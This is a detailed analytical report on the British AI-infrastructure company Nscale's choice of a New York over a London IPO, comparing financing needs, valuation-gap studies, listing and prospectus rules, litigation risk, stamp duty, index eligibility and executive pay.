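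Lenders would provide most of the money for Nscale's data centres, and they do not need the company's shares to be listed on any exchange. Deutscher reports that Nscale had raised more than $4.6 billion of debt in 2026 before it issued the convertible notes. Nscale was a private company at the time.

In August, Nscale (2026) arranged to borrow up to $1.85 billion for its campus in Ward County, Texas, and up to $1.2 billion for a site in Madison, North Carolina. It can draw the money in stages as the work proceeds. The borrower in Texas is a separate company that Nscale set up for the purpose, so the lenders are concerned mainly with that site, its chips and its customers. The rating agency gave both loans investment-grade ratings, meaning it considered default fairly unlikely. The European lenders to the Narvik project committed $790 million. A London listing would have made little difference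 to any of these loans.

The amount Nscale raises in its IPO could affect how much it can borrow in total. Lenders usually want shareholders to pay for part of a project, so that shareholders lose money first if it goes wrong. If lenders to Monarch asked shareholders to cover a fifth of the $30 billion, Nscale would need $6 billion of equity. A $3 billion IPO and the $3.36 billion of notes would provide $6.36 billion, leaving $360 million for its other sites. At the same ratio, Nscale could borrow $4 billion less for every $1 billion less it raised in the IPO.

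The interest rate matters as well. If Nscale borrowed the whole $30 billion and repaid it in six equal yearly instalments, interest would come to about $8.4 billion at 8%. At 15%, it would be about $15.8 billion, more than the $14.6 billion left from the Anthropic contract after building costs. In October 2026 investors were demanding about 15% on one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, according to 张. Nscale should pay less on loans secured against a site with a strong customer, but such loans were also becoming harder to get. Goldman Sachs found that the average price of a sample of riskier data centre bonds fell from $101.50 in June to $94.70 in October.

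Higher interest rates are a problem for Nscale wherever it lists, but they also make equity funding more valuable. Nscale will have to sell more shares, or notes that convert into shares, after the IPO, and this need is the best capital-raising argument for New York. In September 2025 Nebius, already listed on Nasdaq, sold $2.75 billion of convertible notes and $1 billion of shares within days of announcing a large contract with Microsoft. That was more than London's IPOs raised in the whole year, and came a few months before Nscale prepared its first American draft.

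A London-listed company can also raise billions more from its shareholders, as National Grid did. But Nscale would have been asking its shareholders to fund losses and unbuilt data centres, possibly every year. No similar company had tried that in London, while Nebius had just done it in New York.

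## Would American investors have valued Nscale more highly?

American investors would probably have paid more for Nscale than investors in a London IPO, but the difference would probably have been smaller than the usual comparisons suggest. Those comparisons come from the debate over the valuation gap, the claim that investors pay less for a company listed in London than for a comparable one listed in New York. A higher valuation lets a company raise the same amount of money by selling a smaller stake.

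Analysts usually measure the gap with the price-earnings ratio, a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. In spring 2026 Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that this ratio was 30% lower for British shares than for American ones based on past profits, and 35% lower based on forecast profits. At a 35% discount, a share with a forecast profit of $1 would sell for $13 in London if it sold for $20 in New York. The gap had earlier been 40% to 50%.

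These averages are misleading because the two markets contain different companies. Suppose investors everywhere pay 30 times profits for technology companies and 10 times for banks, miners and oil companies. A market where technology companies earn half the profits would have an overall ratio of 20, and one where they earn a tenth would have a ratio of 12. The second market looks 40% cheaper, yet a company that moved from one to the other would be worth the same.

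The real markets differ in this way. Britain and America had similar ratios a decade ago, according to Bank of Scotland's *Half of UK investors expect to add to domestic stocks*, and America's then rose with its technology companies. Julia Hoggett, as head of the London Stock Exchange, called the overall comparison "a meaningless number for any individual company", in City A.M.'s *Is the London Stock Exchange really the world’s bargain bucket?*

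### Comparing like with like

Comparing companies only with others in the same industry removes little of the gap. The fund manager Schroders did this in 2024 and found a median British discount of 36%. British energy companies, for example, traded at 7.1 times forecast profits and American ones at 11.1 times. Goldman Sachs also found a double-digit discount in every British sector, according to *More UK companies could relist in US* (2024).

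Companies in the same industry can still differ in how fast they grow and how much they earn. Rathbones, a British wealth manager, accounted for this in January 2024 with a regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. It used data on more than 1,000 companies worldwide, 140 of them listed in the UK. The average British company had a forward price-earnings ratio 32% below that of the average American one. The gap fell to 28% after adjusting for sector, and to 22% after also adjusting for growth and quality, using measures such as sales growth and profitability.

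When Rathbones repeated the exercise with data from 2015, it found no significant British discount, and it attributed the later discount to pessimism after the 2016 Brexit vote. But when it compared share prices with sales or assets instead of profits, British companies were still cheaper than American ones, though no cheaper than similar European ones. Rathbones took this to mean that American shares were expensive. A company choosing where to sell shares has as much reason to pick New York if American shares are expensive as if British ones are cheap.

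Wright, Thornhill and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *A reality check on international listings*, which they produced for the think tank New Financial with HSBC's research arm. They put the valuation gap between European and American markets at more than 30%, but found that most of it disappears after allowing for American companies' higher profitability and faster forecast growth.

| Study | Comparison | Before adjusting | After adjusting |
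|---|---|---|---|
| Panmure Gordon, in Estates Gazette's *‘Brexit scarring’ costs listed companies £500bn* | UK with the rest of the world, 2022 | 37% | 20% |
| Rathbones | UK with US, January 2024 | 32% | 22% |
| Wright and colleagues | Europe with US, 2025 | Over 30% | Most of the gap disappears |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the use of forecasts. Share prices depend on what investors expect, so forecasts should explain more of the gap than past results do. But if investors are too optimistic about American companies, the forecasts will be too high as well. Adjusting for them will then hide the optimism, even though a company selling shares in New York would still benefit from it.

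Dan Rasmussen of the investment firm Verdad found a larger effect from the listing itself. Alpha Architect (2025) describes his regression on the world's 1,000 largest stocks, which controlled for size, quality, profitability, investment and sector. Higher quality explained about a quarter of the American premium, and being listed in America explained about half. But Rasmussen's model accounted for only 37% of the variation in valuations, so the apparent effect of an American listing may reflect other differences that he did not measure.

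Rasmussen also found that companies earning more of their revenue in the United States did not have higher valuations. Rathbones found the same discount for British multinationals as for companies that earn all their revenue in Britain. Nscale therefore could not have counted on its American customers and sites to protect it from a London discount.

### A measure that works for loss-making companies

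Nscale had no profits, so it had no meaningful price-earnings ratio. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2020), in *Is Financial Globalization in Reverse After the 2008 Global Financial Crisis?*, used Tobin's q, which can be calculated for companies without profits. It divides the market's value of a business by the value of its assets in the accounts. A company with $10 billion of assets that investors value at $20 billion has a q of 2.

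The three economists calculated q for nearly 20,000 companies in 52 countries between 2001 and 2018. They found that foreign companies listed only at home had lower values than similar American companies, but those also listed on a major American exchange did not. The gap for companies from developed countries widened by 31% after the 2008 financial crisis. In the May 2026 revision, *The US Equity Valuation Premium, Globalization, and Climate Change Risks*, the increase is 36%. Foreign companies with American listings kept their advantage over those listed only at home.

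This looks encouraging for a British company going to New York, but the companies chose where to list. Those with the best prospects have the most to gain from American investors, and might have had high valuations wherever they listed.

Doidge and colleagues found that the gap did not widen for technology companies in developed countries, but widened almost twice as much for companies with many physical assets as for others. Nscale sells to the technology industry but spends its money on buildings and machines, so it is unclear which result applies to it.

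Evidence on technology companies alone is mixed. *How the City is trying to bust the ‘myth’* (Conchie) reports that a 2023 study of such companies in Britain, Europe and America by the investment bank Peel Hunt found that their valuations depended on performance, not on where they listed. *The Value Gap* (Becker, Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) found that the difference in total market value between American and European companies is greater in research-heavy industries. But total value also reflects how big companies have grown, so this does not show that investors would pay more for the same company in New York.

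Comparing similar companies in pairs avoids some of these problems but creates others. UBS compared pairs such as BP and Exxon Mobil and found that 55% of the American companies traded at a premium of more than 10%. The rest were within 10% of their British counterparts, a difference that James Arnold of UBS called a rounding error. Conchie offers the shoemakers Birkenstock and Dr. Martens as a counterexample. Each had revenue a little over $1 billion, but New York investors valued Birkenstock at about £6.5 billion while London investors valued Dr. Martens at £1.2 billion. But Birkenstock was growing quickly and Dr. Martens had warned investors about its profits, so the exchange can't explain the whole difference.

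### Companies that moved

A company that switches exchanges gives a cleaner test, because the business stays the same. Invezz (2024) cites JPMorgan research showing that companies that moved their listings to the United States often narrowed their valuation discount to American rivals. Its examples were CRH, a building materials maker, and Ferguson, a plumbing supplier.

The London Stock Exchange reached a different conclusion after looking at four large companies that had moved. Their valuations had changed only moderately relative to their peers', which the exchange attributed to "industry trends rather than the change in listing", according to Oman Observer's *Listing in the US would cost double, warns LSE* (2025). CRH and Ferguson already did most of their business in North America, where construction was strong, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in their valuations came from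 the move and how much from the market. The London exchange loses business when companies leave, while JPMorgan earns fees from American listings, including Nscale's if it goes ahead.

Hanke and Hofmann (2025), in *The Effect of Listing Geography on Stock Prices*, tried to separate the two by comparing the share prices of 15 companies that had left the European exchange Euronext for New York with those of a control group of 15 similar companies. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in the market, cancels out. Over a standard 53-day window, the movers' shares fell 4.77% relative to the control group.

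That is the opposite of what the valuation gap predicts, but Hanke and Hofmann acknowledge that 15 companies are too few to settle the matter. Investors usually learn of a move months in advance and may bid up the shares then, so a window around the relisting itself could miss that gain.

### How British companies have done in New York

Those companies already had a market price when they moved, but Nscale would be selling shares to the public for the first time. The London Stock Exchange has often cited the record of British companies that did the same in America, counting 20 that had raised more than $100 million through listings there since 2014. By the end of February 2025, four were trading above their original price, nine had left the market and seven were down by an average of 85%.

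An earlier count, in City A.M.'s *Land of milk and honey?*, is consistent with this. The 22 British companies it covered fell by an average of 38.1% over ten years. Those that had merged with listed American shell companies between 2019 and 2022 fell by 89.5%.

Ficenec (2025) examined each company in *City exodus* and found a more varied record. The table shows some of these companies, with percentage changes calculated from the share prices he gives.

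| Company | Starting price | Later price | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markit, financial data | $24 | $109 | +354% | S&P Global bought it after a merger |
| Nord Anglia, schools | $16 | $32.50 | +103% | Private equity bought it |
| Travelport, travel booking | $16 | $15.75 | −2% | Private equity bought it |
| King, mobile games | $22.50 | $18 | −20% | Activision bought it |
| Soho House, members' clubs | $14 | $6.50 | −54% | Still listed in March 2025 |
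| Farfetch, online fashion | $20 | $1 | −95% | Coupang took it private |

The number of companies that left the market is therefore a poor measure of how investors fared. Nord Anglia's shareholders doubled their money, while Farfetch's lost nearly all of theirs.

The type of company matters too. Ficenec looked at ten biotechnology companies that had moved to the United States, and only one was still showing a gain. Biotechnology companies often lose money for years on drugs that may never work, and they go to America because investors there will fund them. Ficenec points out that one success in ten is not unusual in that business, wherever a company lists.

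Newly listed shares also tend to do badly. Rathbones cites a study of nearly 10,000 American IPOs over more than four decades, which found that they typically lagged well behind the market in the following three years. London has had failures too. Deliveroo sold shares at 390p in 2021 and accepted a takeover at 180p in 2025. A fair test would compare British companies in New York with similar British companies that went public in London in the same years.

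Wright and colleagues came closer to that test by comparing 130 European companies that listed in America between 2015 and 2024, 51 of them British, with the European market. Seventy per cent were trading below their listing price, and their average return was −9%, compared with 8% for the European market over the same periods. Research by the data company Mergermarket, which The Currency reported in 2026, also found that European companies listed in America had done worse over ten years than those listed at home.

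But a share price that falls after an IPO may show that New York overvalued the company at the start, and does not show that New York undervalued it. Farfetch sold shares at $20 that later proved to be worth far less, so the sellers got a very good price and the buyers a bad one. London's figures are a warning to people who buy shares in British companies in New York, but much less so to a company that wants to raise as much money as possible on the day of its IPO.

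Later falls in the share price do hurt a company that has to sell more shares, as Nscale would. They also hurt its existing owners, most of whom agreed not to sell for 180 days, and the staff it pays partly in shares.

### What Arm's success shows

Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, is the best-known British success in New York. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it for $32 billion in 2016, when it was listed in London. Arm listed on Nasdaq in September 2023 at $51 a share, which valued it at about $54 billion. By 30 September 2025 it was worth $149.88 billion, according to Euronext.

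Most of this rise came after the IPO, as the AI boom lifted chip companies around the world. In hindsight, SoftBank sold those first shares cheaply. Supporters of New York often cite the rise as evidence of the valuation gap, and a London listing might have produced a lower price in 2023, but Arm's later gains don't show that it would have.

Arm also distorts the averages. The companies Wright and colleagues studied had an average return of −9%, but this rises to 29% when they are weighted by size, largely because Arm gained 142% and the Swedish music service Spotify gained 239%. When Arm chose Nasdaq, it was profitable and had been serving customers for decades. Nscale is also a British company involved in the AI boom, but it has little else in common with Arm that would help an investor value it.

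### The price Nscale wanted

Bloomberg put Nscale's target valuation at about $30 billion, 张 reports. ServerNews' *Британский необлачный провайдер Nscale подал заявку на IPO в США* (2026) cites the *Financial Times*, which put it at up to $35 billion. Either target would have been more than double the $14.6 billion valuation from the Series C round in March. Investors later suggested a much lower range.

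New money accounts for some of that increase. A company's value normally rises by the cash it receives, so $3.36 billion from the convertible notes and $3 billion from the IPO would have raised Nscale's valuation from $14.6 billion to about $21 billion. For the remaining $9 billion to $14 billion, investors would have had to value the business itself more highly than they had in March. Nscale's contract with Anthropic, signed since then, gave them a reason to do so.

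When a company has no profits, investors can compare its price with its revenue. Doubling Nscale's first-half revenue of $140.6 million gives a yearly rate of about $281 million, but this understates the rate by June because revenue was growing so fast. The Next Web put first-quarter revenue at about $37 million, which leaves about $104 million for the second quarter. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $414 million.

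| Measure of yearly revenue | Revenue | Multiple at $30bn | Multiple at $35bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual revenue, July 2025 to June 2026 | $163m | 184 | 214 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $281m | 107 | 124 |
| Second quarter of 2026, times four | about $414m | 72 | 84 |
| Contracts once fully running | about $18.1bn | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Using the second quarter cuts the multiple by about a third. Both methods estimate annual revenue by assuming that customers keep paying at the same rate, instead of using what Nscale has actually earned over a year. The last row assumes that Nscale builds everything it has promised. It also makes the shares look cheaper than they are, because Nscale would owe many billions more by then and lenders are paid before shareholders.

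CoreWeave's IPO is the nearest precedent. Wang and Vinn report that it went public in March 2025 at about $23 billion, 12 times its 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion. By early 2026 it was worth $46 billion to $48 billion, about nine times its 2025 revenue. Nebius, which was smaller and growing faster, was worth roughly $21 billion at the end of 2025, around 40 times its revenue for the year.

These prices were current when Nscale prepared its first American draft, so they are a better guide to its choice than September's prices. They gave its directors good reason to think that Americans would pay a lot for a neocloud. But they did not support a valuation anywhere near 184 times the past year's revenue, which is the fairest figure for comparing Nscale with its rivals.

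Nscale's bankers could have made a better case by comparing the companies' valuations with their signed contracts. CoreWeave had about $27 billion in contracts at its IPO, including a new deal with OpenAI, and investors paid about 85 cents for each dollar of them. Nscale was asking for 29 to 34 cents per dollar of its $103.4 billion in contracts. Investors would want part of that discount because Nscale might never build the capacity, whereas CoreWeave already had a large business in operation.

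Nscale argued that it should be priced higher than its rivals because of the vertical integration that Payne promises, according to The Next Web. The Next Web also reports that Crusoe, another AI infrastructure company, was worth close to $30 billion while still private, so a company could evidently reach that sort of valuation without listing on a stock exchange.

According to The Week, FT Alphaville, the *Financial Times*'s markets blog, questioned the $35 billion target because Nscale was making large losses and had been worth less than half as much six months earlier. The price depended on investors staying enthusiastic about computing infrastructure. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called Nscale a "puny, relatively new entrant". This scepticism makes New York look more useful to Nscale, if the more enthusiastic investors were there.

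### Why the price might have been higher in New York

CoreWeave and Nebius were already listed in America, so analysts there could reuse their estimates for those companies when valuing Nscale, and fund managers could check the valuation against the two companies' market prices. London has no listed rivals of this kind, so investors there would have had to rely more on what Nscale said about itself.

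Less uncertainty can raise a share price even if nobody expects higher profits. Investors work out what a future sum is worth today by dividing it by (1 + r)ⁿ, where r is the yearly return they require and n the number of years they must wait. Suppose they expect Nscale's shares to be worth a hypothetical $80 billion in five years. If they require 20% a year, they will pay about $32 billion now. If they feel less sure of the business and require 25%, they will pay about $26 billion, or 18% less. The effect is large because nearly all of Nscale's value lies in the future.

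Comparison can also lower the price. CoreWeave lost about a quarter of its market value in one week in October 2026, and Nebius fell 32% in two weeks, according to 张. Few investors would pay the same price for Nscale after that. A London listing would have given little protection, though, since investors there can see American share prices too.

Liquidity, the ease of buying and selling shares without moving the price, is a weaker argument for New York. Investors pay less for shares they may struggle to sell. But Wright and colleagues found that most of America's advantage in liquidity disappears after adjusting for differences in how markets are organised and how they record trades. They confirmed, however, that more analysts follow companies in America. Nscale planned to sell only about a tenth of the company in the IPO, so relatively few shares would have been available to trade at first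 on either exchange.

British investors' reliance on dividends might have mattered more. Dividends provide about 70% of the returns on UK-listed shares but less than 40% in the United States, according to McKinsey's *UK capital markets*. Nscale needs all its cash for building, so it is unlikely to pay a dividend for years. Arnold's warning that smaller companies get lost in New York applies less to a company worth $30 billion, particularly one in an industry that American investors already follow.

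However, IFR, a capital markets publication, argues that international investors have closed the gap between American and European valuations in the past when a company was attractive enough. If the same American funds set the price in both places, the choice of exchange should make little difference to the valuation.

Rathbones's 22% gives a rough idea of what was at stake, although it describes the average established company and not a neocloud. At a valuation of $30 billion including the new money, Nscale could raise $3 billion by selling a 10% stake. With a 22% discount, it would be worth $23.4 billion and would have to sell 12.8% to raise the same amount. Its existing owners' shares would then be worth $20.4 billion instead of $27 billion. Even a 5% discount would have cost them $1.5 billion, so they had reason to prefer New York even if they thought the valuation gap mostly didn't exist.

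## How do the rules, taxes and share indices of the two markets differ?

By September 2026, London's rules were no stricter overall than New York's for a company like Nscale, and some were lighter. New York still had a small tax advantage and made it easier to sell new shares repeatedly. But a New York listing also meant more paperwork and a greater risk of lawsuits, so rules and taxes alone gave Nscale little reason to choose it.

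### London's listing rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rewrote London's listing rules on 29 July 2024. Until then, most large British companies joined a "premium" tier, which required a three-year financial record and shareholder votes on big deals. The FCA replaced the tiers with a single category for commercial companies and dropped many of the conditions.

| | London's premium tier before July 2024 | London after July 2024 | New York, for a company filing as Nscale did |
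|---|---|---|---|
| Extra votes for founders | For five years, with limits | No time limit | No time limit |
| Very large purchases or sales | Shareholder vote | Public announcement | Vote mainly if the company pays with many new shares |
| Large deals with a major shareholder | Vote by the other shareholders | Board approval, an adviser's opinion and an announcement | Review by independent directors |
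| Financial record | Three years | No minimum | Two years of audited accounts for newer companies |

Dropping the requirement for a three-year record mattered more to Nscale than the change to founders' votes, which attracted the most attention. Nscale was less than two years old when it sent the SEC its first draft in February 2026, and would have struggled to join the premium tier under the old rules. The voting change did not matter to Nscale because it plans to give every ordinary share one vote.

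London's new rules on deals with major shareholders also suited Nscale, because Aker is both its largest shareholder and a business partner. The old rules might have required the other shareholders to vote on a transaction such as Nscale's purchase of Aker's share of their Norwegian joint venture. London now requires disclosure and an adviser's opinion that the terms are fair.

Britain's Takeover Code could still have been inconvenient for Aker, which slightly favours New York. The Code governs bids for UK companies listed in Britain, and normally requires an investor who reaches 30% of the votes to offer to buy everyone else's shares. Aker (2026) expected to own up to 27.3% of Nscale's share capital if it met all the conditions of the joint venture deal. Issuing shares in the IPO would reduce that stake, but Aker might later want to buy more. The Code does not cover a British company listed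 only in New York, so Aker could pass 30% there without making an offer.

### Selling more shares after the IPO

Nscale needs to keep raising money after it lists, so the rules on later share sales matter more to it than to most companies. Britain relaxed these too, and the changes took effect on 19 January 2026, four weeks before Nscale's first draft. Under the new rules, described in *Publication of Final UK Prospectus Regime Reforms* (Raja, Boeris and colleagues, 2025), a company already on the London market can issue new shares equal to 75% of its existing ones before it has to publish another prospectus, up from 20%.

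London had become the easier market for paperwork. At a valuation of $30 billion, Nscale could have sold about $22.5 billion of new shares there without a prospectus. In New York, a company normally has to publish reports for a year before it can use the short registration form that allows quick share sales.

The bigger obstacle is existing shareholders' right to buy new shares first, which stops a company from shrinking their stakes without their agreement. This right comes from English company law, so it would apply to Nscale plc on either exchange. Shareholders can waive it with a 75% vote, and British companies that list in New York often obtain a broad waiver, lasting up to five years, before their IPO.

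British investors are less generous. Since 2022 their guidelines have supported yearly waivers for new shares worth 10% of the company, plus another 10% for an acquisition or a specific investment. At a $30 billion valuation, the two would let Nscale sell $6 billion of shares a year to whomever it liked, twice what it hoped to raise in the IPO. Under the guidelines, companies with heavy capital needs may ask for more. Nscale could also have raised larger sums by offering shares to all its existing holders, as National Grid did, but such an offer takes weeks, during which the share price could fall.

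New York therefore has a moderate advantage here, though it comes from what investors expect and not from anything the FCA could easily change.

### What a company can tell investors about the future

Nearly all of Nscale's value lies in data centres it has not built, so the law on forecasts matters more to it than to most companies. Companies tend to leave forecasts out of a prospectus because investors can sue if the forecasts prove wrong. The new British rules are meant to change this by reducing liability for some forecasts.

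Normally, a company that puts a misleading statement in a British prospectus has to prove that it was not negligent. For a "protected forward-looking statement", the investor has to prove that the company was reckless or dishonest. Raja and colleagues list the conditions for this protection. The statement must:

- contain financial or operating information that is a number, or that a reader can calculate;
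- be impossible to prove wrong except by later events;
- estimate when the thing it describes will happen;
- be something a reasonable investor would probably use in deciding whether to buy;
- carry a label identifying it as a protected statement.

Nscale's plan to have 2 gigawatts at Monarch in the first half of 2028 could qualify, because it has a number and a date. Its illustrative figure of $13.6 billion in yearly adjusted earnings would qualify only if Nscale estimated when it would earn that much. The $103.4 billion of contracted revenue would not qualify, because it describes contracts customers have already signed.

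American law is stricter about forecasts in IPOs. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by companies already on the market, but it excludes IPOs. American courts take clear warnings about risk into account, so a company that makes a careful forecast still has some defence. London nevertheless had the advantage for a company that wanted to show investors its own projections.

London's disclosure rules on cash would have been more demanding for Nscale. In a British prospectus, a company must state whether it has enough working capital to meet its obligations for at least the next twelve months. Clifford Chance's *The New UK Prospectus Regime* (2025) notes that this statement can't receive the lighter treatment. A company filing in the United States must also discuss its cash needs, but it doesn't have to state so directly whether it has enough.

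Nscale had not yet secured the financing for its Anthropic contract, so it might have had to state in a London prospectus that it lacked enough working capital and explain how it would cover the shortfall. Since July 2024, companies have been able to list despite such a statement, but few would want one near the front of their prospectus.

Britain also added a requirement that companies report on climate change under recognised standards if their prospectus identifies it as a material risk. The SEC adopted climate rules in 2024 but suspended them, and stopped defending them in court in 2025. This gives New York a small advantage for Nscale, which is planning its own power plant at Monarch.

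### Lawsuits

Shareholder lawsuits are the biggest legal disadvantage of listing in New York. Under American law, a company is liable for an important false statement in its registration statement even if it made an honest mistake. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the facts properly, but the company can't.

Investors can claim the difference between what they paid, up to the IPO price, and what the shares are worth when they sue. If Nscale raised $3 billion and its shares then fell by half, the claims could reach $1.5 billion. The company would owe less if it proved that something else, such as a drop in all AI shares, had caused part of the fall. Most cases that survive the early stages settle for far less than the maximum.

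American procedure makes such cases easy to bring. One investor can sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares, lawyers often work for a percentage of any money recovered, and the loser does not normally pay the winner's legal costs. In England, investors must join such a case individually, and the loser usually pays much of the other side's costs.

In January 2026, after construction delays at one of CoreWeave's sites, investors sued the company, accusing it of overstating its ability to meet customers' demand. Nscale, which is in the same industry, could face the same kind of claim. It has had similar delays at Glomfjord, and Monarch is a much larger project with strict deadlines.

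A London IPO could have avoided most of this risk while still selling shares to American funds. Companies listing in London can sell shares privately to large American institutions without registering them with the SEC. Those investors could still sue for fraud, but not under the stricter rule for registration statements. This strongly favours London, especially for a business whose plans depend on finishing buildings on time.

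### Why did Nscale file on Form S-1?

Many foreign companies listed in New York qualify as foreign private issuers, which exempts them from some American disclosure rules. These issuers usually file for an IPO on Form F-1, but Nscale filed on Form S-1, the form for domestic companies.

A company incorporated abroad loses foreign private issuer status if it meets both of these conditions:

1. US residents hold more than half of its voting shares.
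2. Most of its directors or most of its executives are US citizens or residents, or more than half of its assets are in the United States, or it runs its business mainly from there.

A company registering for the first time applies the test as of a date within the 30 days before it files. Nscale probably met the second condition when it sent its first draft in February, because four of its seven directors lived in the United States in 2025. The result therefore depends on whether Americans held more than half the votes.

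Aker held 9.3% before the Series C round, so Americans would have needed about 55% of the remaining shares to hold a majority in February. By July Aker held 22.68%, which raised that figure to about 65%. Nvidia's non-voting shares do not count, and too little is public about the other holders to work out the American total.

Cooley (2025), a law firm that advises technology companies, notes that many companies which qualify as foreign private issuers still file as domestic ones. Some do so because they think it looks better to investors, and others because they expect to lose their foreign status soon. Arm used Form F-1 for its 2023 IPO but later also moved to domestic reports, although SoftBank of Japan still owned about 90% of it.

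Press accounts of Nscale's filing give no reason for its choice of form. Nscale may have already failed the test for foreign status, or it may expect to lose that status. The IPO and the convertible notes would reduce Aker's stake to about a fifth, and Americans would probably buy many of the new shares. Building Monarch would also put most of the company's assets in the United States.

Arqit, a London encryption company listed on Nasdaq, tells investors that its status as a foreign private issuer reduces its reporting duties (Arqit, 2025). The table shows the main differences between the two markets under the rules in force when Nscale prepared its first draft.

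| | Domestic company, such as Nscale | Foreign private issuer, such as Arqit |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Every quarter | Every year, with half-year figures |
| Accounting standards | American | American or international |
| Major events | Report within four business days, for a set list of events | Report what the company publishes or must publish elsewhere |
| Executive pay | Figures for named executives | Often a single total |
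| Private briefings to selected investors | Restricted by an SEC rule | Exempt from that rule |

Nscale does get some relief from disclosure rules as an "emerging growth company", a status for newer companies of any nationality. Rijo reports that this lets it provide two years of audited accounts instead of three and disclose less about pay. The status lasts up to five years but ends early if yearly revenue passes $1.235 billion, which Nscale would easily exceed if it delivered its contracts.

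The form weakens one possible explanation for choosing New York. Foreign companies sometimes list there partly because they can follow lighter rules than their American competitors. Nscale was preparing to follow nearly the full set, so it can't have expected much lighter disclosure requirements. This favours London.

### Stamp duty

Britain charges buyers of existing shares in UK companies a 0.5% stamp duty, but people who buy new shares issued in an IPO do not pay it. The United States has no comparable tax on buyers.

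In the November 2025 Budget, the government announced that investors would not pay the tax when buying a company's shares in the first three years after it lists in the UK. The exemption covers companies that listed on or after 27 November 2025, so it would have applied to Nscale.

Investors in New York could buy Nscale's shares without paying stamp duty, even though the company is domiciled in Britain. The Depository Trust Company (DTC), a clearing system, holds most shares on American exchanges on behalf of brokers. When an investor buys shares, the DTC updates its records, but the legal owner is still a company linked to the DTC. Britain generally does not charge the 0.5% duty on these transfers.

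British law instead has a 1.5% charge for putting shares into such a system, paid once in place of the tax on every later trade. But the charge does not apply to shares that a company issues to raise money, and an exemption also covers moving existing shares into the system as part of a listing. Nscale's IPO should therefore not incur the charge.

For a purchase worth £10,000, the tax would be as follows:

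| Purchase or transfer | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| New shares from Nscale in an IPO, in London or New York | None | £0 |
| Existing shares in London, during the first three years | Exempt | £0 |
| Existing shares in London, after three years | 0.5% | £50 |
| Existing shares in New York, inside the DTC | None | £0 |
| Existing shares bought outside the DTC, on paper | 0.5% | £50 |
| Existing shares put into the DTC later, without an exemption | 1.5% | £150 |

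A small British investor might not save anything by buying in New York, because many brokers charge 0.5% to 1% to change pounds into dollars, or £50 to £100 on a £10,000 purchase.

For a company, the question is how much the tax lowers its share price. Investors will pay less for shares if they and every later buyer face a charge. If the tax lasts indefinitely, a rough estimate of the loss is:

loss in value = (tax rate × share of the company that changes hands each year) ÷ (investors' required return − growth rate)

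Suppose half of Nscale's shares changed hands each year and investors required a return 5 percentage points above its growth rate. The 0.5% tax would then reduce the company's value by (0.5% × 0.5) ÷ 5%, or 5%. The three-year exemption delays the tax, which cuts the loss to 5% ÷ 1.05³, or about 4.3%. At a valuation of $30 billion, the exemption would reduce the loss by about $200 million, to almost $1.3 billion.

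The real cost would be lower, because market makers do not pay stamp duty and some investors avoid it by using derivatives, contracts that follow a share's price without transferring the share. If taxable trades covered only a fifth of the company's shares each year, the loss would be about 1.7% after the exemption. Stamp duty gives New York a modest advantage, and the new exemption reduces it less than it first appears.

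Nscale's corporation tax depends on where the company is resident for tax and where it earns its profits, not on where it lists its shares.

### Automatic buyers

An index fund holds the shares in a published index, in proportion to each company's size, instead of having managers choose companies they expect to do well. When a company joins the index, these funds have to buy its shares. They usually count only the shares the public can trade, so if a company sells only a small part of itself, they buy fewer of its shares at first.

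Suppose Nscale listed in London at a valuation of £26 billion with a tenth of its shares available to trade. If index funds owned 10% of the available shares in each FTSE 100 company, they would buy £260 million of Nscale. They would buy more once the existing shareholders were free to sell.

The index providers often revise their entry rules. The table shows the rules as they stood in the winter of 2025–26, when Nscale was preparing its first draft.

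| Index | Main conditions | Nscale in New York |
|---|---|---|
| FTSE 100 | Listing in London's main category; rank among the largest companies there | Not eligible without a London listing too |
| S&P 500 | American by the index provider's test; a year of trading; profits in the latest quarter and the last four combined; value of at least $22.7bn | Not eligible while it loses money |
| Nasdaq-100 | Listing on Nasdaq; rank among its largest non-financial companies | Not eligible on the New York Stock Exchange |
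| Russell 1000 | American by the index provider's test; rank among about 1,000 of the largest American companies | Depends mainly on where its assets are |

Nscale could eventually join the S&P 500 even though its parent company is British. The index provider considers whether a company files American annual reports, where its main listing is, and where its fixed assets and revenue are. Filing as a US domestic company and building Monarch would both help Nscale qualify, but its losses would keep it out for now.

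The Russell 1000 uses a different test. If a company's place of incorporation, head office and main exchange are not all in one country, the index provider checks whether most of its assets are in one of those countries. If most of Nscale's assets were in the United States, where it chose to list, it could count as American for the index. If most were in Norway, which is not one of those countries, the provider would look next at revenue and then, if revenue did not settle the question, at the head office in London.

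London had the initial advantage because Nscale, at the valuation it wanted, could have expected to join the FTSE 100 within months, even without making a profit. New York offered much larger indices but no certain date for joining them. CRH, a profitable company, moved its main listing to New York in September 2023 but did not join the S&P 500 until December 2025.

Joining an index probably adds little to the share price. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* that the unusual gain from joining the S&P 500 fell from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the 2010s. Investors now often buy early in the hope of selling to the index funds. Index membership is therefore a weak argument for either London or New York. It also doesn't explain well why Nscale chose the New York Stock Exchange over Nasdaq, since that choice ruled out the Nasdaq-100.

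### Would British investors have objected to Payne's pay?

Payne's £17.2 million pay for 2025 would have stood out in London, where a typical FTSE 100 chief executive receives between £4 million and £5 million. Young compares it with the £17.7 million that the drug company AstraZeneca paid its chief executive, Pascal Soriot. AstraZeneca is highly profitable, whereas Nscale makes large losses.

The new share award would have attracted attention too. Young reports that it represents about 2.5% of Nscale's shares and is worth up to $350 million. Those figures imply a valuation of about $14 billion, close to the one from the March funding round. If Nscale were valued at $35 billion, 2.5% of the company would be worth about $875 million. Of the award, 40% depends on the share price, another 40% on how much computing capacity Nscale brings into service, and the rest on other operating targets.

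British investors resist large pay packages but don't always prevent them. More than a third of the votes at AstraZeneca's 2024 annual meeting went against a new pay policy that allowed Soriot to earn more, but the policy still passed. British investors' guidelines have become more flexible since then, partly to help companies compete with American employers.

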